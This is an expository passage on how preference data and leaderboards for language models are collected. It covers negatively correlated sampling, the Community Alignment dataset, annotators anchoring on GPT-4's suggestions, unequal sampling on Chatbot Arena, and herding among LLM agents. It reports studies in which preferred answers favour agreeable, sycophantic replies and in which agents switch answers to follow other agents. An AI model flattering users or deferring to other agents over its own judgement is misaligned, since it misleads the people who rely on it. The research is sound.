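Developers usually fill a candidate set by drawing answers independently from one or more models. Zhang and colleagues found that raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, doesn't reliably produce a wider range of values. A model can give the same secular advice in many different words. On average across the models, four answers drawn at a high temperature included at least one traditional answer in only 15% of cases and at least one survival answer in 30%.

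In negatively correlated sampling, one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Zhang and colleagues did this with a short prompt that asked one model to write four answers together, representing "diverse values". The prompt didn't name any values, but coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values.

Drawing more answers independently would be a poor substitute. If each draw has a 4% chance of being traditional, four draws include a traditional answer 15% of the time, and it takes 23 draws to reach 60%. Few annotators would read 23 answers to every prompt. If a model never gives a traditional answer to some prompts, extra draws won't help on those prompts.

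To find out whether coverage affects what a model can learn, the researchers used prompts from PRISM, a dataset that they describe as the most diverse open preference dataset before their own. They compared three sets of candidate answers: independent draws from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from the one Llama model. GPT-4o played the part of an annotator with a particular value and picked the answer that fitted it best. The researchers then tried to teach that value to two Llama models by four methods:

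- putting ten examples in the prompt
- fine-tuning on the chosen answers
- direct preference optimisation
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning

All four methods failed when the candidate answers were drawn independently. The fine-tuned models' answers fitted the value better than the original model's only about half the time, as expected by chance, even when the candidates came from 21 models. When the candidates were negatively correlated, the fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Using negatively correlated candidates also helped with secular-rational and self-expression values, probably because an annotator can't show a preference for secular answers if all four candidates are secular.

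GPT-4o both chose the training answers and graded the results. On a hand-labelled sample, it was right 86% of the time about traditional and secular-rational values, and 78% of the time about survival and self-expression values. Its errors affected all three sets of candidates, so the comparison between them is fair. But the win rates are based on GPT-4o's grades, and people who hold traditional values might grade the trained models lower.

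The experiments also cover only two dimensions of value. That matters little for the negative result, because models that can't learn two of the best-known differences in human values from a dataset are unlikely to learn subtler ones from it. The positive result is narrower, because four answers that differ in religious outlook may still all be long, cheerful and cautious. In that case, people who want something short and blunt can't show it by their choices.

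### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to collect Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At the start of each conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated answers and one default Llama answer.

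In Community Alignment, at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, so the data show how much people disagree about the same answers. PRISM and Anthropic's older HH dataset have one annotator per prompt. The median annotator in Community Alignment completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, which makes it easier to estimate what one person likes.

A later comparison suggests that the way people collect such data affects which preferences appear in it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured whether annotators favour answers that agree with the user. Three of the researchers had also worked on Community Alignment. An automated grader scored the answers in each pair for agreeableness:

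| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Ties are most common in Community Alignment, but they don't explain the whole difference. Excluding ties, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 59% of the time in HH and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The datasets differed most when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In those cases, the preferred answer in Chatbot Arena was the more agreeable one 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, while in Community Alignment it was slightly more often the less agreeable one.

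Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people voting on an open website may choose what they enjoy, while annotators in a study of diverse values may judge more carefully. The datasets also differ in their annotators, prompts and answers, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributes. A reward model trained on only one of them will still learn that dataset's mix of these factors as if it were human preference in general.

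### Annotators who see a model's suggestion

Developers often save effort by having a language model propose a label and asking people to check it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this with 410 annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. In the main experiment, annotators decided which of 20 themes applied to each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

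Without suggestions, the overlap between these majority labels and GPT-4's labels was 40%. When annotators saw GPT-4's labels first, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the page presented them. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI didn't prevent the effect. When a label counted only if all five annotators agreed on it, the suggestions raised the overlap from 8% to as much as 38%.

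The suggestions also changed the apparent content of the conversations. Annotators who worked alone labeled 4 excerpts with the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data, while those who saw GPT-4's text suggestions labeled 19. GPT-4 also looked much more accurate when the researchers graded it against labels it had influenced. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of correct labels a model finds with the share of its labels that are correct, rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

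A majority vote usually cancels individual errors, but it can amplify the effect of a shared suggestion. Suppose each annotator, judging alone, would choose a label with probability 30%. If all of them see a suggestion to choose that label, and each copies it half the time and otherwise judges alone, each chooses the label with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65%. The chance that at least three of five annotators choose it rises from 16% to 76%. A shared suggestion can also increase agreement among annotators, which researchers often take as a sign of good data.

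The task was subjective, so some of GPT-4's labels may have been better than the unaided ones. Annotators found the suggestions fairly helpful, felt more confident with them, and failed simple comprehension checks no more often. They weren't faster, though they probably spent part of the extra time answering a question about the suggestions' quality. For training a reward model, whose opinion a label records matters more than whether the suggestion was good. If an annotator sees a model's suggested answer before choosing her own, her choice is poor evidence of what she would have preferred without it.

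People also accept suggestions that are objectively wrong. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it, and bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. A log of accepted suggestions therefore depends partly on how much work it takes to reject one.

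### Which models meet in an arena

Public arenas avoid some of these problems by hiding the source of each answer. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. She can't favour a model for being famous or topping the leaderboard unless she recognises its style, but the site still controls which models she sees.

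In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, about ten times the highest share for any model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. The site had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and began the investigation after one of its models seemed to appear too rarely.

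LMArena, which operates the arena, disputed parts of this account in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It put the share of open models at 40.9% and objected to a figure of 8.8%. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models, for a total of 38.6%. There is little dispute that sampling was unequal, because LMArena confirmed that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve visitors' experience.

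Showing a model more often mainly makes its score more precise. It doesn't raise the score in the way that a high play count can raise a song's appeal. A model that wins 60% of its votes against a given rival should win about 60% whether there are 1,000 comparisons or 100,000. IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported the overall leaderboard for early October 2026. Gemini 4 Argon had 1,525 points from 4,892 votes, with a margin of error of 9 points, and one version of Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,498 points from 84,095 votes, with a margin of 3. Older models have had longer to collect votes, so these totals don't show how often the site samples each one.

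LMArena (2025) stated that it showed models more often when their scores were higher or more uncertain, and that reweighting kept the scores unbiased. Reweighting can correct for how often models are compared, as long as the chance of one beating another stays stable. Singh and colleagues argue that retiring models can undermine the statistical model behind the scores. For example, a retired model is never compared with newer models or tested on newer kinds of prompt, so its score depends on comparisons that may no longer be typical.

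Unequal sampling can also influence later models, because companies can train on the prompts and votes they receive. If high-scoring models appear more often, their developers get more data, which may help their next model score higher. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. The experiment makes this feedback loop plausible but doesn't measure how large it is on the arena.

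Companies can also test several versions of a model privately and release the one that scores best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each had 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, luck alone would put the top score about 13 points too high. That is close to LMArena's estimate of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If the released version then collected 27,000 new votes, the error would shrink to about 1 point. Under its 2025 policy, LMArena therefore marks the score of a previously tested model as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after its release.

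Arena has since changed its sampling rule and now describes a public model's chance of appearing as "typically uniform, with adjustments" (Arena, 2026). At least one model in every comparison must be public, but up to 80% of comparisons can include an unreleased one. The written policy is limited evidence of what visitors see, since Singh and colleagues reported signs of unequal sampling even after Arena committed in December 2024 to consistent rates. Counting each model's appearances per day is a better check.

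A leaderboard's first place can also be much less certain than it looks. Researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the top model in one arena dataset, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. The two leading models were nearly tied, so a learner should use the scores and their margins of error and give little weight to which model is first.

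### The French government's arena

*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar service run by the French government. Visitors compare two anonymous answers and learn which models wrote them only after giving feedback. Between October 2024 and February 2026, the site collected more than 250,000 votes, and about 89% of its prompts were in French. It offered 104 models, most of them open. The site publishes its votes, so outsiders can count how often each model appeared. That count is worth doing because the paper doesn't explain how the site chooses which models to compare.

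The site requires no account and records no ages, occupations or regions. This protects privacy but prevents analysts from correcting for an unrepresentative audience. Schools and universities use the service heavily, and an online course was expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. A model could rise on the leaderboard just because more of the voters are students.

Herding can also occur in the classroom. The organisers provide materials for workshops in which groups discuss the models' answers. If participants vote after the discussion, thirty votes from one room may contain far fewer than thirty independent judgements, even though nobody knows which model wrote which answer. Recording whether a vote came from a workshop would let an analyst compare those votes with the rest. Termignon and colleagues also warn that people may favour long or confident answers and that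 a slow response may count against a model, and blind voting does not remove these influences either.

### Herding among language-model agents

An AI agent, meaning a language model that acts on someone's behalf, can follow a crowd too. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) had agents answer multiple-choice questions alone and then again after seeing another agent's answer, which the researchers had chosen. Agents changed their answer 3% of the time when the other answer matched their own, 48% when it was the option they had considered second most likely, and 29% when it was the option they had considered least likely.

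Agents switched most often when they had given their own answer a low probability and the other agent's answer a high one. Only 9% adopted their second choice on a set of school science questions, compared with 61% and 69% on two sets of opinion questions. Agents therefore followed others most on questions with no correct answer, where a learner wants to know what someone prefers.

In larger groups, how often agents switched answers also depended on how Cho and colleagues presented the other agents' answers. When agents saw the number or percentage of agents behind each answer, they rarely switched if most of the group agreed with them and switched much more often if most disagreed. People in the experiments on majorities were similarly sensitive to which option was ahead. Agents also switched more often when they read the opposing answers first, or when those answers came with reasons. Prompting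 agents to conform more, or to conform less, had little effect.

On factual questions, agents became less accurate after seeing their second choice endorsed. The design makes this result likely, because an agent whose first choice is right can only switch to a wrong answer. In other tests of group work, the settings that most encouraged herding produced the highest rate of switching (63%) and the highest group accuracy (29%).

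### Shopping agents and the choice log

An agent that buys a kettle for its owner may read the same star ratings, "bestseller" badges and ranked lists as a human shopper. Cho and colleagues measured their rates on quiz and survey questions, so those rates don't predict how strongly a badge would influence such an agent. Agents are much easier to test than people, though, because a researcher can show an agent the same page again without any memory of the first visit carrying over.

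Suppose an agent picks kettle A in 300 of 1,000 runs without a badge and in 600 of 1,000 runs with one. The difference of 30 percentage points has a standard error of about 2 points. Under the logit rule, the badge adds 1.25 to the kettle's utility for this agent. The same test could measure the effect of moving the kettle up the list or raising its rating from 4 to 4.5 stars. The researcher would have to repeat the test after each update to the model, and with several kinds of instruction from the owner.

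Agents can concentrate choices even without badges or ratings. Those that run on the same language model share its tendencies, so many of them may make the same choice for the same reason. Suppose 600 people choose between two kettles for themselves, and 45% choose A. Another 400 leave the decision to agents built on one model, and all the agents choose A. The log then contains 670 purchases of A and 330 of B. A learner that treats them all as human choices infers a utility gap of 0.7 in A's favour, although the people who chose for themselves preferred B by 0.2. If the shop displays these sales, A's inflated sales may also influence later human shoppers and agents.

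An update to the model could then look like a sudden change in public taste. The error becomes circular if developers use such a log to train the same language model, because the model would learn its own habits as if they were people's preferences. Recommenders that add a language model's guesses to their training data have a similar problem, except that here each record comes from a real purchase.

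An agent's choice can still contain information about its owner. If she asked for a quiet kettle under £40 and five kettles qualify, her instruction is direct evidence of what she wants, but the choice among the five may reflect only the agent. A useful log would therefore mark the purchase as an agent's and keep the instruction, the model version, the options the agent examined and any popularity cues on the page. It should also record whether the owner approved the purchase beforehand, and whether she later kept, returned or rated the kettle. Even her approval may be weak evidence, since Schroeder and colleagues found that people readily accept a model's suggestions.
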